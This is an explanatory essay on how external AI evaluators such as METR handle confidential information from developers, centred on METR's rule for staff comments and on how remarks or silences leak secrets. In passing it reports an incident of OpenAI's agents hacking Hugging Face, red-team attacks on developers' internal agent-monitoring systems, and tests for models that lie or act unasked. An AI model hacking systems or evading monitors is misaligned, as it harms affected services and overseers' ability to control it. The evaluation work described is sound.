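# What external AI evaluators may say publicly about AI developers

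## External evaluators and the confidential information they hold

External evaluators are organisations outside artificial intelligence companies that test the companies' models or review their safety claims and practices. The companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are called developers or labs. Evaluators can do some of their work with public material, such as a released model or a published safety policy. For the rest, they need unreleased models, internal documents and conversations with staff, which developers provide in confidence. Evaluators also publish reports, give interviews and answer questions about the developers whose confidential information they hold. Contracts and the evaluators' own policies determine most of what they may say publicly.

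The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Apollo Research looks mainly for deceptive behaviour in models. SecureBio measures what models can do in biology. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. Governments also have evaluators, and the best known is the UK's AI Security Institute.

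Some of their tests measure how capable a model is in areas such as hacking or biology, and a developer may respond to a high score by making the public version refuse requests in those areas. Other tests look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and finding it may lead the developer to postpone a release. Evaluators also examine the developers themselves. METR has reviewed the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models, attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

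No law obliges a developer to admit any of these organisations, though the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators, as NPR reported. A developer therefore chooses which evaluators to admit and on what terms, and the terms nearly always include secrecy.

### What each kind of access teaches an evaluator

An evaluator can test a model that is already public without the developer's agreement. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels three of them "No company involvement", all on Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The other 19 were partnerships. When no company is involved, the evaluator's own measurements are the only information it has that the public could not find out, and after publishing them it has none. Another team with enough skill and money could repeat the tests.

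But these tests may miss a good deal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits can leave an evaluator with too few runs for a statistically significant result. Any danger the tests do reveal is in a product the public can already use.

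An evaluator that tests a model before release normally signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), promising not to pass on what it learns. How much it learns varies widely. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about the model, and time to test it. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only enter prompts and read the outputs. "Grey-box" access also lets it see some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. "White-box" access lets it see all of the internals and retrain the model. Information can include the training data, the developer's internal test results and the design of the model's safeguards.

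More access improves an evaluator's tests but also gives it more information to keep confidential. A competent evaluator can use a model's next-word probabilities to work out details of its size and architecture that the developer never meant to share. Someone who has studied the safety filters knows how to get round them. An evaluator that works for several developers can also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, a risk that Charnock and colleagues raise but consider manageable.

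Evaluators hold nonpublic information, meaning anything learned through privileged access or a confidential relationship that the public cannot obtain, well before they have their first test result. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to closed off even from most METR staff. The most restricted level covers a nonpublic model's capabilities, the timetable of its evaluation and the identity of the developer that supplied it. METR gives each such model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its researchers by default call the developer the "playful-panda lab", even when both people in the conversation know which developer it is. This caution makes commercial sense, because a competitor would gain something just from learning that a particular developer had a new model ready for testing in a particular week.

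Evaluators can hold secrets of this kind without having examined the model thoroughly. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five, according to a disclosure that NPR cited. The standard under which SecureBio made the disclosure says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

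Evaluators who work inside a developer can learn about security weaknesses that an outsider testing a finished model cannot see and that would be useful to an attacker. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

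METR received more confidential information when it assessed how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models whose training runs had ended between July and October. Anthropic still referred to these models by codenames made up for the purpose ("Model 2", "Model 3", "Model 4") and did not share its internal names.

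Including the unreleased models changed METR's answer. Anthropic had publicly estimated that its progress was running at 1.7 times the earlier pace, and METR estimated 1.9 times with those models included. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. So for some months, a few METR researchers had good evidence on a disputed public question that others in the dispute lacked.

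An embedded evaluator, as the term came to be used in autumn 2026, works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have access like that of employees. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described METR's assessment as separate from that programme in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). For confidentiality, the two arrangements differ in degree. People who spend weeks among a developer's staff and systems will probably learn things that no one decided to show them, and these are harder to list in a contract than test results.

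### From the GPT-4 tests to the access of 2026

METR's first evaluations were improvised. In early 2023 the team, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It gave GPT-4 tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself and keep running on its own, such as renting a server with a credit card. Beth Barnes, who led the team and later METR, recalled in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a 2023 interview, that the team had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as the web browser and carried out the model's commands.

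The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never had the version that OpenAI released. METR denied in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had audited either model. It added that the work "was all under NDA" and that it had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. Little had changed in law or contract by July 2024. Barnes said that month in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that METR worked with developers under NDA and had to ask their permission afterwards to publish.

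During 2025, external evaluators began to examine developers' reasoning as well as their models. Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low, and it shared drafts with METR both before and after redacting the passages it meant to withhold from the public. METR then published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic again shared an unredacted report when METR (2026) reviewed its argument about the later Claude Opus 4.6.

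Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model produces before it answers), and described how it used and monitored AI internally. None of the four had an approval right (a contractual power to stop publication) over the joint public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. By November, METR was describing its data from Anthropic as "unprecedented access", in words quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

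That is a large change in three and a half years, but it mostly reflects METR's experience with a handful of developers. SecureBio had four days with Astra in the same year.

### How METR pays for its work

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

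METR takes no money from AI developers and turns down donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept free use of the developers' models. Developers normally charge for use by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and METR describes its free tokens as "significant". It uses them for evaluations, research and its own engineering.

METR receives no fees from developers, so a developer that disliked one of its reports could not respond by cutting them off. It could still withdraw the free tokens or decline to share its next model. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that the free usage and its work with nonpublic models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts staff of AI developers, and that some people on the project in question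 had close personal relationships with employees of such companies.

### Reports and remarks

Evaluators speak publicly about developers in two quite different ways. One is the report on an agreed evaluation. The evaluator and developer agree beforehand on what evidence the evaluator will see and what the developer can have removed from the report, and they have time to argue over individual passages. The finished report is an official statement by the evaluator's whole organisation, and it can be severe. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also criticised a staff survey in the report for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

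The other is a comment made outside any report, such as an answer in an interview or at a conference, or a post on social media. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Cotra was a member of METR's technical staff but described the investigation as the work of colleagues. She said she based her claim on her reading of the report and the policy, and Mowshowitz quoted the remark in his newsletter. Anyone can check the claim against those two published documents, but readers can't tell from the remark alone whether Cotra had also seen the passages that Anthropic removed.

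A confidentiality agreement forbids an evaluator to disclose a secret, but it is much less clear about an opinion that the secret helped to form, if she leaves out the secret itself. For example, a researcher might test an unreleased model and be asked by an interviewer a week later which developer is furthest ahead. She would have no agreed text and no colleague to mark the confidential passages, and she could not forget what she saw. Her listeners would want her opinion largely because they suspect she has seen more than they have.

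A non-disparagement clause, a promise not to speak ill of a company, can restrict comment on public facts, which a confidentiality agreement leaves open. Barnes signed one when she left OpenAI in 2022. She told AXRP that her duties of confidentiality already covered whatever she knew from private sources, so the clause made a difference only when she wanted to comment on public facts. METR also chooses to comment sparingly on such facts. Barnes said that METR was not an advocacy group and did not give general opinions on how much it liked different developers. She compared its staff to people who measure the air quality in a chicken barn, rather than those who write angry letters about it. METR has a written rule that allows its staff to comment on developers only from public information.

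## METR's rule for commenting on developers

METR published part of this rule on 17 February 2026, in its post on how it protects confidential information. The excerpt, about a hundred words long, comes from section 2.d.i of METR's internal confidentiality policy. It is informal guidance for staff and is less precise than a contract would be.

### The text of the rule

METR tells its staff, "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info." Any comment should be "rigorously substantiated by public information only and caveated as such". Readers must therefore be able to check all the evidence behind a comment, and "rigorously" means there must also be enough of it. For example, a METR researcher who repeated a newspaper column's charge that a developer is careless would need public documents or test results to support it, even though the column itself is public.

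A speaker uses the caveat to tell listeners that she is relying on public evidence alone. METR has published no model wording for it. Cotra's remark about Anthropic, which she said she based on two published documents, had roughly this kind of caveat. A speaker who gives the caveat must make sure it is true, because if private knowledge shaped her view, she has misled her audience about that.

METR's staff may discuss specific points about a developer, meaning claims about one identifiable feature, document or result, but METR asks them not to make "overall / blanket statements" about one developer or all developers. For example, staff may point out that a developer's frontier safety policy (FSP), the document that sets out how it will handle severe risks, lacks a component that METR recommends. They may also say that METR found one developer's model better than another's at general autonomy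 tasks, which a model carries out by itself.

The two discouraged examples are "[Lab A] has nothing that comes close to this level of capability" and "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". Public information can hardly ever support such claims about what developers cannot do. Developers have models they have not released or even announced, so the public record shows only what they could do some time ago. A METR researcher who made either statement would be guessing or passing on something she had learned in confidence, and her listeners would probably assume the second.

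One of the permitted examples, by contrast, is a criticism. So in METR's examples, staff may criticize a published document but may not offer sweeping reassurance about capabilities. However, the phrase "overall / blanket statements" is broader than the examples and would also cover a remark such as "Lab A doesn't take safety seriously".

METR's experience with its own research gives another reason to avoid broad claims. METR (2025) recalled that many people took its paper on the length of tasks that AI models can complete to cover all tasks, when METR meant software tasks that a computer can score automatically. A later METR study found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. METR expected many people to see only the main chart, so it built up the title and subtitle piece by piece to include as much context as would fit, which nobody can do when answering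 a question in an interview.

METR words its ban on nonpublic information more firmly than its guidance on blanket statements. The ban begins with "Don't", whereas METR asks staff to "please avoid" the two blanket statements. This request applies only outside official communication (statements that METR issues as an organisation).

### The origin test and the support test

In the first sentence of METR's rule, "based on" can refer to what prompted a comment or to what supports it. That gives two tests: whether private knowledge prompted the comment (the origin test) and whether public evidence is enough to justify it (the support test). The rule's second sentence clearly sets the support test. The first sentence may set the origin test as well, or it may only restate the support test.

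Some statements pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a METR researcher learns in confidence that a developer has been using a new model internally for a month without testing it for dangerous capabilities. She remembers a passage in the developer's published safety policy, which she read a year earlier and thought little of, that requires such tests only before a public release. That evening she writes on social media that the policy should require tests before internal use too. She quotes the passage and says she is relying only on the published text.

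Her post passes the support test, because any reader can look up the passage and judge the argument, but it fails the origin test, because she would not have written it without the secret. A remark can also fail only the support test. For example, a colleague who has never had access to that developer might say, from a general impression and without public evidence, that its next model will disappoint.

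To be workable, the origin test should depend on whether information that is still private prompted the statement, not on where the speaker first learned a fact. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before deployment and, according to its list of updates, published a summary on 22 September 2026. The researchers who ran the tests knew the results before they were public. If that disqualified them from ever mentioning the results, they could not make the comparison between models that METR expressly permits.

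It isn't clear whether METR meant to set both tests. If it meant only the support test, the first sentence of the rule adds nothing to the second. This is only weak evidence that METR meant both, since staff guidance is often repetitive. In an online comment, Barnes made the same distinction as in her AXRP interview, between criticism "based on something you observed internally" and criticism based on public information. The researcher in the example fits neither category, because she observed something internally and then used a public text to make her criticism.

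Each reading has a drawback. A colleague can apply the support test to a draft by looking at the evidence, but only the speaker can apply the origin test, and even she may not know why a particular passage came to mind. If METR applied the origin test strictly, it would restrict the people with the most access most heavily, since anything they noticed about a developer might be influenced by what they had seen there. But if METR applied only the support test, a researcher could start from a secret and search the public record until she found enough to justify saying nearly the same thing, and the timing of her remark might then reveal the secret.

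A researcher could ask herself whether she would have made the same remark at the same time without access. She could also ask a colleague who has no access how he interprets the public evidence, although her choice of question would give him a hint. METR has not published a procedure for this.

### Safety policies and model rankings

A gap in a published safety policy is very close to METR's first permitted example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Eight included conditions under which the company would halt the development of a model, but those of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI did not. A METR employee could therefore have said that Amazon's published framework had no such conditions, and any reader could have checked this in the framework.

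The employee would have to keep to what the document says, however. "Amazon has no plan for halting development" is a claim about the company, and companies may have unpublished plans. An employee without inside knowledge could not support the claim, and one who knew Amazon's plans would be disclosing or misrepresenting them.

The document also has to be current. METR's December comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and counted Anthropic among the eight. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. After that, METR staff could no longer rely on the comparison when commenting on Anthropic's policy.

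The same document shows how easily a general statement can become inaccurate. Its summary says that "the policies" set conditions for halting both development and deployment, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve policies, and for halting deployment in nine. That part of the summary seems to date from August 2024, when METR had compared only three policies, and it may well have been accurate then.

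Public evidence fully supports some general statements. For example, by METR's count, all twelve policies include measures to limit the misuse of a model after its release. This claim covers every company on the list, and a reader could verify it in an afternoon. METR asks staff to avoid blanket statements but does not say whether complete public evidence makes one acceptable. The examples it discourages concern capabilities, which are mostly hidden, rather than published documents.

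A middle course is to say which developer a criticism applies to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". A METR employee who agreed could follow the rule by saying which company's framework lacked which of these.

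METR's second permitted example covers rankings of models, and METR publishes figures for making them. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. An employee could say that METR found Claude Opus 4.5 to have a longer time horizon than GPT-5.

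To be rigorous, she would have to add that the estimates are rough. The confidence intervals, 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 117 to 480 for GPT-5, overlap a good deal. The size of the gap also depended on the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's on METR's earlier set of tasks (289 minutes against 138), but only about one and a half times as long on the new set. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so anyone quoting the figures after that would need the revised ones.

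Saying that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI would be a much larger step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its figures as "a complete record of the most capable models". In May 2026, for example, METR had no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in its figure. This can be long after the measurement began, and in the meantime some of its staff may know that the published ranking is about to change.

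The ranking example also shows that METR evidently regards its own published results as public information, even though outsiders cannot fully check them. METR has released its analysis code and raw data, so a reader can recalculate a time horizon, but it keeps some of its tasks private, so an outsider cannot rerun the whole test.

### A system card and an unreleased successor

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. Suppose a METR researcher has spent two weeks testing a developer's unreleased model and found that it does far better at a hacking task when she gives it more time and better tools. The system card for the developer's current public model reports a low score on a similar task. She suspects that the company's testers gave that model too little time, and she wants to tell an interviewer that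 the card understates what the model can do.

If she says only that, she fails both tests, because her reason is the behaviour of a secret model and she has given no public evidence. She may be able to find some. The card might state how long the testers let the model run, and someone else might have published higher scores for the same model from longer runs. She could then cite both documents in a specific statement that any listener could check. That statement would pass the support test but still fail the origin test, because she looked for the evidence after seeing the successor.

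METR could go further and test the public model again with more time. It would not need the developer's permission, and it would be publishing evidence about a product people already use. The support test would plainly allow this. A strict origin test would forbid it, at least until the developer released the successor, because the idea for the experiment came from confidential work. The published excerpt does not settle the question.

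The strict answer seems hard to defend in this case. The new result would describe only the old model, and users of that model have an interest in knowing what it can do. The developer's competitors might still work out why METR had suddenly returned to an old model. METR could reduce that risk by retesting public models on a regular schedule, so that no single retest stood out.

### Secrets that the press has reported

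Suppose METR has tested an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement. A newspaper then reports, citing unnamed sources, that the model exists and can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. METR's excerpt does not define "public information", so a researcher who knows the model cannot tell from it whether she may discuss the story.

The information is public in the sense that anyone can read the newspaper, but the article is poor support for a claim about the model because readers can't check whether it is true. The researcher can, since she has tested the model herself. If she speaks as though the report is accurate, she confirms it, and readers learn something they could not have learned from the article. It would be safer for her to discuss only what would follow if the report were true, or to decline to comment.

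Information can be accessible to outsiders without being public, as one of METR's own security problems shows. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that a bug in its public website for viewing test transcripts had exposed a database of unpublished results. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it accidentally included some from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR believes that no attacker used it. Unlike that data, an announcement on a developer's own website is clearly public. A press leak falls somewhere between these two cases, and METR has not said whether it would count leaked information as public.

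METR gives its staff standard responses to sensitive questions but has not published them. Conjecture, another AI organisation, has published rules on the same problem. Its *Information Hazard Policy* sorts information into secret, private and public, and tells staff not to volunteer that they are keeping a secret. If asked directly, they should admit that they are following a policy of keeping some things hidden, and explain why. A METR researcher could answer a question about a leaked model in much the same way, without confirming or denying the story.

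### Official statements about the whole industry

METR itself makes industry-wide claims and has planned to do so regularly. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a programme to assess whether the AI industry "in aggregate" poses significant near-term risk from loss of control. METR would assess each participating company and combine the results into a public report. The Frontier Risk Report of 2026 followed this plan.

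A claim in such a report would break the rule if a researcher made it on her own behalf, because it covers several developers at once and depends partly on evidence that readers cannot see. METR's exception for official communication deals with the problem of covering several developers. The exception comes at the end of the sentence about blanket statements, so on a plain reading it allows METR as an organisation to make such statements.

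The exception does not clearly address the second problem, because METR attached it to the examples of blanket statements and not to the ban on using nonpublic information. METR does use nonpublic information in official reports, with the developer's agreement. For example, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on additional nonpublic materials from Anthropic and on private information from an earlier review. METR disclosed this in the text and described the process in an appendix. It therefore told readers that they could not check everything for themselves, which is the opposite of the caveat it asks its staff to give.

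METR can also correct an official report. It published that review in an original and an updated version because it expected Anthropic to revise the underlying report. METR promised to update the review again if Anthropic's public version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. A researcher can correct a sweeping remark made on a podcast too, but few of the people who heard the remark will see the correction.

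METR has not defined "official communication". Its reports clearly qualify, and the written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate in September 2026 presumably does too. METR published the testimony on its website and described it as covering "industry-wide patterns in AI agent risks". It is less clear whether the exception would cover Painter making the same points in a television interview, or a researcher summarising a new report on social media.

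Replies to readers' questions are another unclear case. In an online discussion, Lucas Sato of METR listed the kinds of material that METR had left out of a published report after OpenAI reviewed it. The omitted material included some longer extracts from a model's reasoning. Sato added that none of the omissions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Nobody outside METR and OpenAI could check that claim, so it would fail the support test if the rule applied. The rule may not apply, because he was describing METR's report rather than OpenAI's conduct.

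Staff can avoid much of this difficulty by attributing a finding to the report. "METR's report found that no participating company had this capability" is a specific statement about a published document, and it resembles the permitted example that begins "METR found". "No company has this capability" is a blanket statement in the speaker's own voice, and it also covers companies that METR never examined.

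### Confidentiality levels and training

A researcher can follow the rule only if she can tell which of the things she knows are public. METR therefore starts the names of documents and Slack channels with one of six confidentiality levels. The levels cover information about models, METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. Staff cannot share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

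METR's August security update has a simpler scale with four categories. From least to most sensitive, they are material that METR has published, unpublished results that involve only public models, results from private models, and information such as a developer's training methods, release dates or internal incidents. METR has not explained how these categories correspond to the six levels, but they help show that, under the comment rule, METR's test results for a public model are not public until METR publishes them. An employee who has seen a draft score for a public model therefore has nothing public to cite, even if no developer has asked her to keep the score secret.

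METR also tries to limit how much each person has to keep in mind. Only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see what the model produces. For each evaluation, METR makes a separate copy of its testing code that only those researchers can open. A METR researcher may therefore know no more about a given developer than a well-read outsider, in which case she can comment on it with little risk of failing the origin test.

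New staff get individual confidentiality training, in which they practise answering a colleague's sensitive questions in realistic settings. This is sensible because the comment rule is hardest to follow in conversation. METR also gives staff rules of thumb, answers to common questions and a list of likely slips. Some of these slips don't involve public comment, such as naming a secret project in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Others reveal a fact without stating it, such as confirming that METR has no access to a model.

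When something goes wrong, staff can report it in a dedicated Slack channel. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews what led to them. It also praises people who handle confidential information carefully. It has not published the log, so outsiders cannot tell how often staff comments on developers have caused trouble.

METR has published only excerpts of the policy, and the passage about comments has three gaps marked with ellipses. One follows the words "Any comments", and the missing text could limit the rule to certain kinds of comment or certain audiences. Another falls between the two permitted examples. The examples name Lab A, Lab C and Lab D, so METR probably cut one about a Lab B. The full policy includes guidance on edge cases, which may answer some of the questions above, and it may contain other exceptions. METR has not said who can approve a doubtful comment or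 what happens to an employee who breaks the rule. It said its description of the measures was accurate as of 17 February 2026 and subject to change, and its list of updates up to 5 November includes no later post about the policy.

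## What a comment or a silence can reveal

A METR researcher can follow the comment rule and still reveal a confidential fact without stating it, through what she says, denies or leaves out. This is disclosure by inference. Suppose that she and a newspaper columnist both write that no developer's model can yet break into a company's network without human help, and that both cite the same published test results. Readers learn more from her than from the columnist, who has seen only those results, because they know she may have tested unreleased models and they doubt that she would write something she knew to be false. Although all the evidence she cites is public, her willingness to make the claim is new information.

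### Confirmations, denials and the choice of facts

An evaluator can confirm a secret while declining to discuss it. If a reporter asks about a developer's next model and a METR researcher replies, "I can't discuss the results of those tests," she has confirmed that METR ran tests. It would be safer to give the same answer she would give about a model METR had never seen.

Selective denials reveal secrets. A researcher who truthfully denies three rumours about unreleased models but declines to comment on a fourth has more or less confirmed it. Each denial may have been harmless by itself, but reporters can compare her answers.

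METR's list of easy slips for its staff to avoid includes confirming that METR does not have access to something, "which reveals information by exclusion". METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Suppose a reporter has heard that METR is testing an unannounced model from one of these five companies but has no idea which, so he gives each a 20% chance. If a METR employee truthfully tells him that METR has no access to Amazon's next model, the chance for each of the other four rises to 25%. After truthful denials about four of the companies, he knows the model comes from the fifth, although nobody at METR has named that company.

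An evaluator without access to a model can easily make the mistake of saying so, because she feels that she has nothing to protect. Her answer can do harm later. If she says in March that METR has no access to a developer's new model, and in April declines to answer the same question, a reporter can work out roughly when the testing began.

A speaker can also reveal something by her choice of public facts. Suppose a developer has published forty test results for its current model, and a researcher who has been testing the successor mentions only one of them in an interview, a middling score for tricking people into handing over their passwords. A competitor might wonder why she picked that result and guess that the successor is much better at the task. This would be weaker evidence than a denial, since she might just find the subject interesting. She could avoid the hint by choosing her facts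 according to a rule set in advance, as METR did when it compared twelve companies' safety policies on the same points.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a remark reveals. In an invented example, the public thinks there is a 40% chance that some developer already has a model that can break into a company's network without help. A researcher is about to give an interview, and listeners know she has tested several unreleased models.

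If no developer has the capability, she will say "no lab is close" with probability 60%. The rest of the time she will be cautious or the subject won't come up. If a developer does have it, she will say so with probability only 5%, perhaps because she has not seen that developer's model. When she makes the statement, the public should revise its estimate as follows:

(0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.60) = 0.02 / 0.38 ≈ 5%

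If she does not make it, the calculation uses the probabilities of silence, 95% and 40%:

(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.38 / 0.62 ≈ 61%

So the evaluator reveals something whether or not she speaks. If listeners also know that she has recently worked with only one developer, most of their new suspicion will fall on that developer.

Now suppose an outsider gives the interview. He would usually have no way of knowing whether any developer had the capability, so he would say "no lab is close" with probability 60% if none did and 50% if one did. His statement lowers the estimate only from 40% to about 36%. The researcher's remark reveals more, even though he may use the same words and public evidence, because she is informed and honest and so would hardly ever make the claim if it were false.

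Listeners are often unsure whether a speaker has inside knowledge. If they think she is equally likely to be informed or an outsider, the results fall between those for an informed speaker and those for an outsider.

| Speaker | Estimate after "no lab is close" | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Informed researcher | 5% | 61% |
| Informed or outsider, equally likely | 23% | 55% |
| Outsider | 36% | 45% |

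METR asks staff to say that their comments rest only on public information. A listener who fully believed this would treat the researcher as an outsider and stop at 36%. For that belief to be accurate, she would have to talk as an outsider would. In the example, when a lab already has the capability, an outsider still says "no lab is close" half the time. A researcher who did the same would sometimes mislead the public about something she knew. With a sweeping claim like this, she has to leak what she knows or mislead people to some degree. That is a good reason for METR to discourage such claims even when the public evidence seems to support them.

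### Codenames and small groups

A listener can infer less from a remark without knowing which developer it concerns. METR uses animal codenames to hide this, and they work better because staff use them all the time. If researchers switched from the company's name to a codename only for sensitive subjects, the switch would alert an eavesdropper. METR also lists poor soundproofing as an easy way to slip up. Someone who hears "the playful-panda lab" through a wall can tell that METR is working with a developer but not which one.

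The UK's AI Security Institute has one codename for each main AI company and another for each pre-release testing exercise, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. An outsider who worked out a company's codename could therefore follow the company from one exercise to the next. METR's codename belongs to a single model, so someone who worked it out would learn about only that model's evaluation. But staff may find a permanent company codename easier to remember, and people who forget a codename are likely to use the real name.

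Neither system hides details that fit only one company. If a researcher says in a café that the playful-panda lab has just postponed a launch, and only one developer has postponed a launch that week, the codename doesn't conceal which developer it is.

Both organisations also limit how many people know. The UK institute divides its staff into groups with different access, keeps a list of names for each group and shares information only with those who need it. This makes leaks less likely and inference harder, because outsiders can't be sure a given employee has seen anything. In the worked example, this kind of doubt weakened the statement's effect, changing the figure from 5% to 23%. Employees who tell people which evaluations they are working on lose that protection.

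### Forecasts on prediction markets

METR's list of slips also includes forecasting on public prediction markets about topics on which staff may have inside knowledge. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price shows roughly how likely traders think the event is. A METR researcher's forecast about an AI developer is in effect a numerical comment. In the worked example, listeners had to calculate the 5% from what she said, but they could read it directly if she forecast it under her own name.

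A pseudonym might not protect her. Anyone can see the bets on the international platform of Polymarket, a large prediction market, but not the traders' names. In *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, examined 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes and classified 12,355 accounts by behavior. According to NDTV's *Inside "Orcas"*, the group identified 556 accounts that typically won a large bet in a niche market soon after opening, and in many cases then cashed out and disappeared. Of these, 152 had bet very successfully on military events and made $8 million in total.

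Their success is weak evidence of inside knowledge, because the group selected the accounts partly for being successful and acknowledged that some traders may just have been lucky. How other traders reacted is more relevant to evaluators. Hours before the strikes on Iran in June 2025, one of the suspected insiders bet on US military action there. An automated account then bet $200,000 on the same outcome, and another large trader bet $100,000. They may have had other reasons, but they seem to have been watching for bets like this. An AI developer's competitors could watch the markets on AI in the same way.

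The method would also miss some insiders. US prosecutors have charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, and he denies the charge. His account was not among the 152, because he built up his position more slowly.

A few weeks after METR published its warning in February 2026, Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported that few of the more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses Semafor had contacted had explicit rules on the practice. OpenAI was an exception, having banned employees from using confidential information to bet and dismissed one for doing so. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that market operators had courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets make prices more accurate. In November,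 AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported that Apple had introduced restrictions too.

METR's warning goes further than OpenAI's ban as Semafor described it, because it covers forecasts as well as bets and applies even when staff only might have inside knowledge. But if a researcher who forecasts on AI every week follows the warning by no longer answering questions about one developer, her followers can guess what she is working on. She would do better to avoid all questions about unreleased models, including the many she has no inside knowledge of.

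### Giving the same refusal every time

The same reasoning applies to interviews. A refusal to comment leaks nothing if the speaker would give it equally often whatever the truth was. Suppose the researcher in the worked example always answers, "We don't comment on unreleased models." She gives this answer with probability 100% if some developer has the capability and 100% if none does, so the calculation becomes:

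(0.40 × 1) / (0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 1) = 40%

The public's estimate stays where it was. Secrecy law has a similar device, in which an agency neither confirms nor denies that something exists.

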